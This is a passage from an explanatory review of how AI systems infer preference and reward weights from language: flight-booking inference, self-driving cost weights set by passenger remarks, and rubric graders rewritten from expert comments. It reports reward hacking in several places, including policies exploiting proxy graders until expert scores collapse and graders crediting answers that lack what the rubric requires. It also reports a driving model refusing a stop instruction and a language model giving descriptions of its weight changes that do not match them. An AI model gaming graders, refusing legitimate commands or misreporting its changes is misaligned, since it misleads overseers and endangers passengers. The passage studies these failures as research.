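| Customer | Flight she wants | P_action | P_reward | Probability of the message | Posterior |
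|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, prefers cheap | JetBlue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Likes JetBlue, prefers expensive | JetBlue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| No airline preference, prefers cheap | American | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No airline preference, prefers expensive | JetBlue | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The probability that she likes JetBlue is now 0.86, and the probability that she prefers expensive flights is 0.57, barely above where it started. If she had asked for "the expensive flight" instead, she would have been booked on the same plane, but the same calculation would give 0.40 for JetBlue and 0.80 for expensive flights.

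The result depends on α, which the request does not reveal. At α = 1, the wording makes no difference in this example, and both probabilities return to two thirds. At α = 0, the system becomes certain that she likes JetBlue and learns nothing about price. Lin and colleagues used one value for everyone and admit that the right reading is often unclear. A customer who writes "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may love JetBlue, or may just need both adjectives to identify the flight. Complaints have the same ambiguity. A customer who writes "the delivery that spilled my soup" may be complaining about the spill or just identifying the delivery.

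The inference also depends on the prior. Lin and colleagues began with every set of weights equally likely because they had assigned the weights with equal probability. If only one traveller in five prefers expensive flights, the request for the JetBlue flight raises the probability that this customer does from 20 to 25 per cent, and the system will rightly go on looking for cheap ones. Another remedy could be to show the customer the statement "you prefer expensive flights" and let her delete it, as with the editable statements that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested on films and moral dilemmas.

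### How well the weights carried over

To test the learned weights, Lin and colleagues used the posterior mean after each message to choose a flight from each of 1,000 random new sets of three. They counted how often the chosen flight was the best one under the customer's true weights, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

The full model's accuracy was 59.1 per cent. Accuracy fell to 52.8 per cent with α = 1, where a message counted only as a pointer to a flight, and to 57.8 per cent with α = 0, where it counted only as a description of tastes. A system given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the other five would reach 60.2 per cent.

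Most of the model's performance therefore came from the description, and adding the choice gained only 1.3 points on average. The relative value of the two changed over the course of a game. With few messages, the description was much more informative, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. Later they mostly repeated themselves, while each choice from a new list still contained evidence about all eight weights. The full model's lead over the description-only version was statistically significant with five or more messages. Although people repeat themselves, the model treats every message as independent given the weights, the same assumption under which one soup complaint sent twice counts as two.

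Two further tests located some of the remaining error. The network that identified which flight a message meant was right 74 per cent of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the updates where it was wrong, the full model's lead over the description-only version grew to 6 points after six messages. They also calculated that accuracy would rise to 62.9 per cent if the system always relied on the right source for each message, either the choice or the description.

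The software updated its estimate after every message without anyone's approval, and unlike the human assistants in the game, it could not ask for help. The customers were also acting out assigned preferences, and real travellers may be less consistent and less willing to explain themselves to a booking site.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, draw a stronger conclusion from what people leave out. They ask a person which of two options she prefers and which features mattered, and assume that any feature she doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. They then swap the unmentioned features between the options to create extra training data. If she prefers a $200 JetBlue flight to a $600 American one and mentions only the airline, the method adds an invented comparison in which she prefers a $600 JetBlue flight to a $200 American one. Peng and colleagues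 report that combining this method with ordinary comparisons worked better than either alone, on both a flight task and a mushroom-choosing task. But the invented comparison is false if she cared about the price and didn't mention it.

### Whether language models update this way unaided

A developer today might skip the speaker model and give the whole conversation to a large language model. How well that works depends partly on whether the language model updates its estimate of the customer's weights according to Bayes' rule.

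*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simplified version of the flight task, with four features and 624 simulated users, one for each possible set of preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After every round, Qiu and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on 100 new sets of flights. The user never describes her preferences, so the experiment tests only the part of the problem that P_opt covers.

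Because the set of possible users is small, a short program, the "Bayesian Assistant", can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. The language models did far worse, and most barely improved. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58. People who played the assistant for some of the same users went from 39 to 47. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference.

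Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models in two ways. In "oracle teaching" the model learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. In "Bayesian teaching" it learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
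|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

Surprisingly, the Bayesian Assistant, which makes mistakes, is a better teacher than one that doesn't. A likely reason is that its guesses always follow from the evidence so far, whereas in the first rounds the right answer doesn't follow from anything the model has seen, so the model can learn little from it.

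The training also helped on tasks the models had not practised. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 per cent on hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent on a simulated web shop with real products. However, in all these tasks a user repeatedly picks from a short list. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more varied problems and found little transfer from one kind to another.

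One of Qiu and colleagues' problems resembles the flight task. A simulated user has hidden weights over eight attributes of films, and the model asks ten questions like "do you prefer this film or that one?" before recommending a film. The score is the recommendation's position in the user's own ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. The untrained model scored 0.50, no better than picking at random. After learning from a Bayesian program that chose the most informative questions, it scored 0.10. The strongest language model in the original benchmark, from 2025, scored 0.16, so a model can evidently make a decent recommendation without special training. Qiu and colleagues' models are also from 2024 and 2025, and they leave open how newer models that reason at length would do, so their figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

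Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 real users to state their flight preferences and then choose from five lists. The untrained models did well from the first round but did not improve with more evidence. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) mention in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models tend to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. Most people have predictable tastes, so this is a reasonable prior, but it doesn't help a traveller who wants something else. All the systems did worse than with simulated users, since people's choices often contradicted what they had said they wanted. The models with Bayesian teaching did better here than the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant ruled out any set of weights that didn't fit a choice, so a single careless click could eliminate the correct set.

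Newer tests examine more closely how the updating fails. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not change the posterior. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt. *BayesBench* (2026) compares a model's probabilities when all the evidence arrives in one prompt with those when it arrives over a conversation, where earlier replies may also influence the model.

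Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained with Bayesian or oracle teaching, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either kind. The Gemma model with Bayesian teaching gave the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one with oracle teaching.

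They also trained simple statistical models to estimate the user's weights from each network's internal activity. When they used these estimates in the standard formula for expected reward, agreement rose to 86 per cent for the first network and 78 per cent for the second. The network with oracle teaching therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations did not fully use.

None of these experiments tests whether a language model draws the right conclusion from a customer's choice of words. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes the research on this question as divided, with some studies finding that language models pick up implied meanings without special training and others finding large gaps.

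An ordinary program can do the arithmetic instead of the language model. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", then used a program to calculate the best flight from the answers. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the model to choose a flight.

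## A car whose planner weights are reset by passengers' remarks

A passenger in a self-driving car can say that she feels dizzy, but not how much the car should raise its penalty for turning the wheel quickly. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) use a language model to interpret such remarks. The model rates the importance of six driving goals on a scale up to 10, and ordinary arithmetic turns the ratings into weights. The passenger gets a plain-language description of the change, and the car adopts the new weights once she agrees. All the tests took place in simulation.

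### How the planner picks a path

About every tenth of a second, the planner generates many random variations on its current plan for steering and accelerating. It predicts where each variation would take the car and calculates S, the negative of that variation's reward. It then averages the variations, giving each a share proportional to exp(−S/τ), so those with the lowest S count most. This is the choice formula from the soup example, with 1/τ in place of β. The car carries out the first step of the averaged plan, and the planner starts again.

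Written out in full, the cost is

S = ω_t·(distance from the planned path) + ω_s·(departure from the target speed) + ω_st·(steering angle) + ω_a·(acceleration or braking) + ω_str·(steering rate) + ω_soft·P + ω_hard·[P > 0.05].

P is the probability of hitting any of the surrounding vehicles, which the planner estimates from another model's predictions of where they will go. The soft collision penalty, ω_soft·P, is proportional to P. The square bracket equals 1 if P is above 5 per cent and 0 otherwise, so the hard collision penalty is a fixed, very large amount that applies only above that threshold. The language model can change the first six weights and the target speed, but not ω_hard.

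### From "I'm feeling dizzy" to new weights

The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Its prompt explains each weight ("Higher → smoother but less reactive") and gives some rules of thumb, such as lowering both steering penalties when the car needs to steer fast. The prompt also contains the current ratings, a description of the traffic, the passenger's remark and the conversation so far.

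The model answers in four steps. It restates what the passenger wants, rates all six weights, sets the target speed in metres per second, and describes the changes without technical terms. Whole-number ratings suit a language model better than the weights themselves, whose nominal values, tuned by hand, run from 0.1 to 300. A program converts each rating λ into a weight:

ω = ω̂ · λ / mean(λ),

where ω̂ is the nominal value. If all six ratings are 5, every weight is at its nominal value. If the model then raises speed tracking to 10, the mean rises to 5.83. The speed weight is multiplied by 10/5.83 = 1.71 and each of the others by 5/5.83 = 0.86. The soft collision penalty falls from 100 to 86, although its rating is still 5.

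The table applies the formula to the ratings that the model gave for two remarks. (The second followed "I am running late" in the same conversation.)

| What the weight penalises | Nominal weight | "I'm feeling dizzy": rating | New weight | "We are very late, please be quick": rating | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the target speed | 2.2 | 5 | 1.89 | 9 | 4.57 |
| Accelerating or braking | 0.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.23 |
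| Turning the wheel quickly | 0.1 | 7 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Large steering angles | 2.0 | 6 | 2.06 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Straying from the planned path | 300 | 5 | 257 | 4 | 277 |
| Collision risk (soft) | 100 | 5 | 86 | 5 | 115 |

When the dizzy passenger has to confirm the change, the system describes it as "gentler turns" with no sudden acceleration or braking, and asks whether this is what she meant. If she says no and explains why, the model tries again with her objection added to the conversation. The planner keeps its old weights until she agrees.

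### What the remark does to the collision penalty

The dizzy passenger ends up with a lower soft collision penalty than the hurried one, but the planner's trade-offs between the six terms depend on the ratios of their weights, which dividing by the mean doesn't change. Relative to speed tracking, the collision penalty is unchanged for the dizzy passenger and 44 per cent lower for the hurried one, so the hurried passenger's car will take more risk to keep up its speed.

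The dizzy passenger's collision penalty has fallen by 29 per cent relative to her penalty for accelerating and braking. The planner will now accept a somewhat higher risk of a collision to avoid braking hard, which she didn't ask for. The model could have prevented this by also raising the collision rating to 7.

The division keeps the six multipliers averaging 1, which stops a model that rates everything 10 from doubling every cost, but it also makes each multiplier depend on all the ratings. *Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the same conversion for a small wheeled robot, and "Be smoother" failed in 2 of 10 attempts. The language model had correctly raised both smoothness ratings, but it had raised the path-following ratings more. For example, if five ratings start at 5, and the two for smoothness go up to 6 while the two for path-following go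 up to 8, the mean rises to 6.6 and the smoothness weights fall by 9 per cent.

The paper's text describes ratings from 1 to 10, which can set the soft collision penalty between 12 and 400. The prompt allows ratings from 0 to 10, and a rating of 0 would remove the soft penalty.

### What the hard penalty protects

The hard penalty is the kind of limit that Jeon and colleagues wanted for safety-critical systems. The passenger's remarks can't remove the very large penalty on a trajectory with a 30 per cent chance of a collision, however late she is.

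Below the 5 per cent threshold, only the soft penalty discourages risk. A 4 per cent chance of a collision is enormous by the standards of human driving, yet it adds 4 points at the nominal weight and 3.4 after the dizzy remark. Above the threshold, the hard penalty is the same for a 6 per cent risk as for a 60 per cent one. If every trajectory is over the threshold, the hard penalty adds the same amount to all of them and doesn't affect the choice. The hard penalty also depends on P, which is only as accurate as the predictions of what other drivers will do.

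One simulation ended in a crash with the hard penalty in place. The car had to join a road from a ramp while another driver refused to give way. Instead of a passenger's remark, the language model was given a description in which the car had already joined the lane, the path ahead was clear and there was no immediate risk of a collision. The model rated speed tracking 7, acceleration 3 and everything else 5. The researchers applied these ratings from the start of the manoeuvre, before the car had merged, and it hit the other vehicle.

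Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say the crash happened because the description ruled out a collision, so the cost function gave risk no priority. But the mean rating was exactly 5, which left the soft penalty at its nominal 100. The danger came from the other weights, which were 40 per cent higher than usual for speed tracking and 40 per cent lower for acceleration. A collision penalty that an expert has tuned for one set of weights may be too small for another.

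A second description, which put safety before progress, produced a soft penalty of 150. The car gave way safely but was slow to pick up speed afterwards. Switching from the cautious weights to the fast ones after the merge solved both problems. The switch requires a person or a scene classifier to recognise when the situation has changed, and the system cannot allow for the possibility that the description is wrong.

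The small robot had stronger protection, because its planner treated collision avoidance as a constraint that every path had to satisfy. It had no collisions in 60 simulated runs down a corridor with people in it. However, the constraint only prevented contact. When told to "Drive carefully", the robot slowed from 2.5 to 1.4 metres per second but came within 15 centimetres of people on average, compared with 22 by default.

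### How the car drove

The other tests used a lane change in traffic and four pairs of remarks. The results for four of the eight remarks were as follows.

| Remark | Average steering rate (rad/s) | Average acceleration or braking (m/s²) | Average speed (m/s) | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 0.67 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 10.2 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.50 | 10.0 |
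| "Be conservative." | 0.71 | 0.28 | 3.14 | 10.4 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.52 | 10.0 |

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues report that remarks about comfort led to less acceleration and slower steering. The dizzy passenger's car did accelerate less and steer more slowly than the hurried passenger's, but on both measures her ride was slightly rougher than normal driving. "Be conservative" produced as much acceleration and braking as "please be quick". These differences may be chance, since the planner samples at random and the paper gives one figure per remark with no measure of spread. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that the car can give a dizzy passenger a smoother ride.

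For the hurried passenger, the model raised the target speed from 10 to 20 metres per second, but the surrounding traffic limited the car's speed and the merge still took 10 seconds. The steering was 37 per cent faster than in normal driving.

### What the passenger confirms

Unlike the Bayesian scheme, this system has no posterior, because the language model outputs a single set of weights. When the model outputs a 7 for steering rate for a dizzy passenger, that 7 may have been nearly certain, or a 6 or a 9 may have been almost as likely. The planner treats both cases alike. The prompt includes the current ratings, but no rule sets how far one remark should move them. In the simulated car of Abi Nader and colleagues, by contrast, a vague remark moved the weights less.

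The system relies on the passenger's confirmation to catch the model's misreadings, instead of using a noise model to estimate how often they occur. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common such misreadings would be. It tested how well seven fairly small language models sorted remarks into aggressive, normal and conservative driving. On average, the models correctly classified 94 per cent of explicit commands but only 72 per cent of indirect ones. Adding three similar examples to the prompt raised these figures to 97 and 82 per cent.

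A passenger's "yes" is weaker evidence that the model understood her if she readily agrees to wrong descriptions. If the model has read an indirect remark correctly with probability 0.72, and she accepts 95 per cent of correct descriptions and 60 per cent of wrong ones because they sound reasonable, her "yes" raises the probability to only 0.80. If she accepts only 10 per cent of wrong ones, it rises to 0.96. The experiments don't show which rate is more realistic. The remarks came from a fixed list, and the supposed corrections were mostly changes of mind, such as "No, I'm feeling better now", so the confirmation step was never tested on a misreading.

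Even an attentive passenger can only check whether the model has understood her wish. The description of the dizzy passenger's new weights didn't mention the collision penalty, and the hurried passenger learned that the car would go faster but not that its target speed had doubled. The passenger who asked for conservative driving would have approved a description promising "smoother acceleration and steering", which the measurements don't support. The same language model writes both the ratings and the description, and nothing ensures that they agree. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful, and their remedy is to let the passenger complain again during the drive. Drivers in the next lane share the risk without being asked to approve it.

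The outcome can also depend on when the passenger speaks. "I am running super late, be super fast" followed by "keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic" led to a target speed of 15 metres per second when the second remark came after the first change had taken effect, and 12 metres per second when it came during the confirmation step.

### Approval before the drive

Experts can do the checking instead, before any passenger gets in. In Bi and colleagues' system, the language model only picks a driving style, and the car loads planner weights that the researchers had already tested in simulation. A misread remark can still select the wrong style, but it can't produce an untested combination of weights. Each style came in three strengths, and these were less reliable than the styles. On a simulated Austrian motorway, the supposedly strongest aggressive setting took longer to change lanes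 than the weakest, at 3.7 seconds compared with 2.5.

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the weights only during training, where the reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. They wrote nine instructions for each of 20 driving situations, ranging from direct commands to hints. For each instruction, GPT-5 proposed the three weights, a preferred speed, and thresholds for safety and comfort, all within preset limits. Experts reviewed the proposals, and the researchers then trained a driving model on the resulting rewards. The trained model takes a passenger's remark as input and has no reward weights to adjust.

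For comparison, they trained a version with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, in which only the thresholds varied with the style. Aggressive instructions raised the efficiency score over conservative ones by less than 3 per cent with fixed weights and by 19 per cent with weights that depended on the instruction, so the second car responded much more to instructions. It was somewhat less safe under aggressive instructions, completing 67.4 per cent of the routes successfully, compared with 71.0 per cent for the fixed-weight version. Under conservative instructions, their success rates were nearly equal.

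Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled that of particular people, giving average scores of 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. These ratings test the driver profiles the system had learned, not how well the system responds to remarks. All the driving was simulated, as it was for Bi and colleagues.

The safety threshold in *Drive My Way* is the minimum time to collision that the reward allows, and aggressive instructions lower it. A passenger's remark can therefore loosen a safety limit, but only as far as the preset bounds and the expert reviewers permitted.

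### Tests in real vehicles

The small robot also ran in a laboratory with four pedestrians, where it followed a user's changing instructions without trouble. For cars, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a road test. The researchers equipped a Lexus with a language model that also takes camera images and drove the car on a test track, with a person always in the driver's seat. The model turned each passenger's remark into six numbers for the car's controllers, three for speed and three penalty weights for steering. There was no confirmation step. Passengers could comment after the trip, and the system stored the comments for use in similar situations.

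Seven people tried both this car and one with default settings, without knowing which was which. After indirect remarks, the human driver took over on 8.3 per cent of trips with the language model and 36.1 per cent without it, consistent with 3 and 13 takeovers in 36 trips. After direct commands, the rates were 5.6 and 19.4 per cent. The default car ignored remarks, so the result shows that people prefer a car that responds, but it is weaker evidence about whether the weights were right. In a smaller test with three people, removing the stored comments raised the takeover rate from 6.7 to 24.4 per cent.

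The model in the Lexus took 1.6 seconds on average to respond. In *LLM4AD*, a review of language models in driving, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) treat such delays as a safety risk when a decision is urgent. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four models off the road, using the published code of an earlier voice-controlled car called Talk2Drive. In Talk2Drive, the language model's answer becomes a command to the vehicle. Some answers came in under a tenth of a second, but some of the more capable models took many seconds. The models made consistent errors in the driving instructions they generated, and one refused an instruction to stop.

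In Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' design, a slow answer or a refusal leaves the planner running on its old weights. A dizzy passenger can tolerate that for a few seconds, but one who has just seen a cyclist that the car has missed can't wait for a description and a request to confirm it.

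## A grader whose rubric is rewritten from expert comments

The simulated car had six penalty weights that a remark could change, but nobody can name the few measurable properties that make a short story good or say how much each should count. A program can check the answers to some tasks, for instance by running code against tests. For other tasks, developers increasingly use a grader with a written rubric, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes.

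*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula. Each rubric item has a weight w, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The grader returns g = 1 if the item is true of the output and g = 0 if it isn't:

reward = (Σ w·g over positive items + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative items) / Σ |w| over all items.

Suppose the soup company trains a complaints chatbot. Its rubric gives 6 points for admitting the mistake, 3 for offering a refund and −3 for blaming the customer. A reply that admits the mistake, offers no refund and blames nobody scores (6 + 0 + 3) / 12 = 0.75. An expert then comments that an apology without a refund is worthless. The developer can reword the first item so that an apology only counts alongside a refund offer, which cuts the score to 0.25. She can instead triple the refund's weight, which cuts the score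 to 0.5, or paste the comment into the grader's prompt as a worked example.

### A scarce expert and a cheap grader

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than an expert has time to give. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use a cheap grader for most of the scoring and correct it with a small number of expert comments. Language models stand in for the human experts. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 comments on 1,000-word stories written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 comments on plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. For each output, the expert writes a long critique and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

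The cheap grader, called the proxy, starts out as the same model as the policy, prompted to grade. For each task, the policy writes a group of answers, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. Ye and Benton therefore judge a proxy by how well its scores, relative to each group's average, correlate with the expert's.

In each round, the policy writes new stories and the expert grades a sample of them. These gradings go into a replay buffer, where later steps can reuse them without consulting the expert again. A program then builds a new prompt for the proxy in one of two ways. It either prompts the expert model to write a complete rubric from ten stories with both graders' critiques and scores, or copies five of the expert's gradings into the prompt in full as worked examples.

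Prompts made this way vary a lot in quality, so the program makes 20, compares each one's scores with the expert's on 800 stories, then keeps the best three and averages their scores. The policy trains against this new proxy for 50 steps, and the expert then grades 100 fresh stories. If the expert's average score has dropped by more than a standard deviation, the cycle starts again with new comments. Otherwise, training continues.

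The method adopts the rubric that agrees best with the expert, without a separate approval step. It also doesn't model noise in the expert's scores, although scores for the same story vary with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. As in the flight-booking game, the researchers supplied some of the preferences, here by instructing the story expert to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Ye and Benton acknowledge that this setup is simpler than working with actual experts.

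### What the comments achieved

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (best attainable score − score before).

Training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings, gives the best attainable score. That score was 39 points above the starting score for stories and 18 points above it for plans, so recovering 35 per cent of the gap means gaining about 14 points on stories or 6 on plans.

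| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert gradings | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | only to decide when to stop | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
| Rubric, rewritten each round | up to 35% | about 3,000 | about 35% | about 30 times fewer than direct training |
| Worked examples for each task | about 35% | about 5,000 | no improvement | – |
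| Fine-tuning, smallest batches | about 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | 100% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round |
| Fine-tuning, largest batches | 100% | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per round |

In the last two rows, the researchers trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's gradings instead of changing its prompt, which worked much better. Rewriting the rubric helped with the stories, but for the plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit marking instructions. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences in the table mean little.

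Rewriting the rubric took very few of the 3,000 gradings. Most were used to choose between candidate prompts and check whether training had gone wrong, so a company that collected only ten thoughtful comments could not tell whether its new rubric worked.

The experiments also give some evidence that the expert's words matter more than the score. A proxy that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores, and each recovered about 80 per cent of the gap on stories. A proxy trained on the scores alone failed within 200 steps in every round, even with the largest batches. However, it also gave its score without writing a critique first, so the lack of expert critiques may not be the only reason it did worse. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of the feedback they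 keep, from the full critique down to a single number, and by that ordering most of what an expert writes never reaches the policy.

### Why old comments stop working

A policy in training can learn to score well by doing things that the grader wrongly rewards. The grader's score then keeps rising while the expert's falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. With the original grading prompt, this happened within a few hundred steps. In one story run with worked examples, the expert's scores collapsed around step 700 because the stories became enormously long and switched between languages.

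Ye and Benton's clearest evidence that the comments have to be renewed comes from training a fresh policy against the fine-tuned proxy from each round. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the untrained policy's. After several hundred steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert better, and those from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap. The first-round proxy, which had learned only from comments on the untrained policy's stories, did not. A comment is evidence about the outputs the expert saw, just as a reward function is evidence about the scenes its designer had in mind.

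Renewing the proxy worked less well for rubrics. After 350 steps, even prompts rewritten from fresh comments generally agreed with the expert less than the first prompts had at the start, and the story scores hardly improved after the first rewrite. In later rounds the proxy gave nearly everything top marks. Its correlation with the expert isn't a reliable warning, since it sometimes stayed positive while the expert's scores fell. This is why the method uses so many gradings to check the policy directly.

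The subject of the comments also changes. In a simulated negotiation described in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), early feedback criticised a seller for dismissive language and for repeatedly rejecting low offers. Later feedback on the same scenario criticised overcomplicated bonus schemes and the lack of a clean closing offer. A comment can even become wrong because the model followed it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports that when feedback about conciseness stayed in the training loop, answers kept getting shorter until their length collapsed. The likely cause is that short answers earned praise, which made the next ones shorter still.

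Sometimes the grader misapplies a good rubric. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader awards the point anyway. To measure how often graders give undeserved credit, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 training responses that had earned credit for a rubric item and had GPT-5.5 delete the text that satisfied the item. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70 per cent. When they trained a model against these graders, its reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

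The MetaRubric method rewords ambiguous rubric items, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a new wording only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement's meaning hasn't changed.

### A comment applied where it doesn't belong

If someone tells a chatbot "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", she probably doesn't want them removed from her birthday messages. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, gave an early account of this problem, which they call overgeneralisation, and a method for limiting it. Their method translates a single comment into three sets of training questions. For a comment asking for bare code in reply to specific Python questions, they would be:

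- in scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python"
- near scope, meaning similar on the surface: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. For each in-scope question the model produces its usual answer and then a version revised in line with the comment. Training teaches it to prefer the revision. On the other two sets, training teaches it to go on answering as before:

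loss = preference loss (in scope) + λ₁ · imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ · imitation loss (near scope).

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Stephan and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 comments, half written by them and half by GPT-4. The table's first column shows how much better the model followed the comment where it applied, with 1 as the maximum. The second shows how much the model's behaviour changed where the comment didn't apply, so 0 is ideal.

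| Method | Improvement where the comment applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training without the two protective terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Full method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The full method obeys comments somewhat less but makes far fewer unwanted changes. However, GPT-4 decides where a comment applies, and the person who made the comment has no chance to check that decision. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring, so the scores could miss cases where it misunderstood a comment's scope.

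Newer models still have the problem when a preference is in their prompt or memory. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user's stored fondness for lively parties made words like "reunion" far more probable in an answer about a moody cat. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models can often identify preferences that don't apply but use them anyway. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99 per cent of such preferences when it only had to label them, but the answers it wrote reflected those same preferences at an average of 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

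Making the model label each preference before answering cut that figure to 1.8, but Gemma then recognised only 64 per cent of the preferences that did apply, down from 88. The second row of the 2024 experiment shows a similar trade-off. Jang and colleagues traced the failure to a general bias towards "apply" that appears as soon as the prompt calls for an answer. Subtracting a constant from the model's score for "apply" reduced the leakage and kept most of the wanted preferences.

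*PersEvalBench* (2026) compared five model graders with human annotators and found the graders unreliable at judging whether an answer used personal information appropriately. They often marked an answer as using irrelevant information when it had ignored relevant information. A whole reward signal can also go wrong, as when a style reward at OpenAI had effects beyond its purpose.

A rubric can at least include a description of when it applies. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) turns comments in the margins of documents into rubric items, each with a description of when it applies and how it differs from neighbouring items. A language model then uses the rubric to predict the reviewer's comments on other passages. When a prediction is wrong, another model revises the items that led to it.

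The gains were small where the comments came from human reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the predictions improved from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals, which is within the variation between runs, and from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays. The largest gain, from 1.2 to 7.4, was on cybersecurity documents that a language model had written. The comments on those documents were generated from an existing rubric, and a rubric is easier to recover from comments that were based on one.

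*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) uses human experts' critiques more conservatively. It starts from the product's existing rubric, keeps or strengthens each item, and adds a new one only where the critiques expose a gap.

### Weights on rubric items

Adding up rubric items reintroduces numerical weights. Ye and Benton had their expert model, a language model, write rubrics and estimate from ten examples how heavily the expert seemed to weigh each criterion.

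OpenAI had fitted such weights by calculation two years earlier. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. Human ratings had proved an awkward way to teach this. When users were at risk of self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a habit often means collecting new ratings.

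Mu and colleagues instead broke the company's rules into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains judgmental language". A grader estimates the probability that each is true of an answer, and these probabilities serve as features in a weighted sum:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ w·φ.

The rules determine which of two answers is better, and a program looks for weights that put the better one at least one point ahead. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 2.0 and a judgmental one 2.5, and the grader is certain which is which. The weight on "judgmental" then has to be −1.5 or lower, to bring the judgmental refusal down to 1.0 or below. If the reward model spread its scores more widely, the same rule would need a larger penalty.

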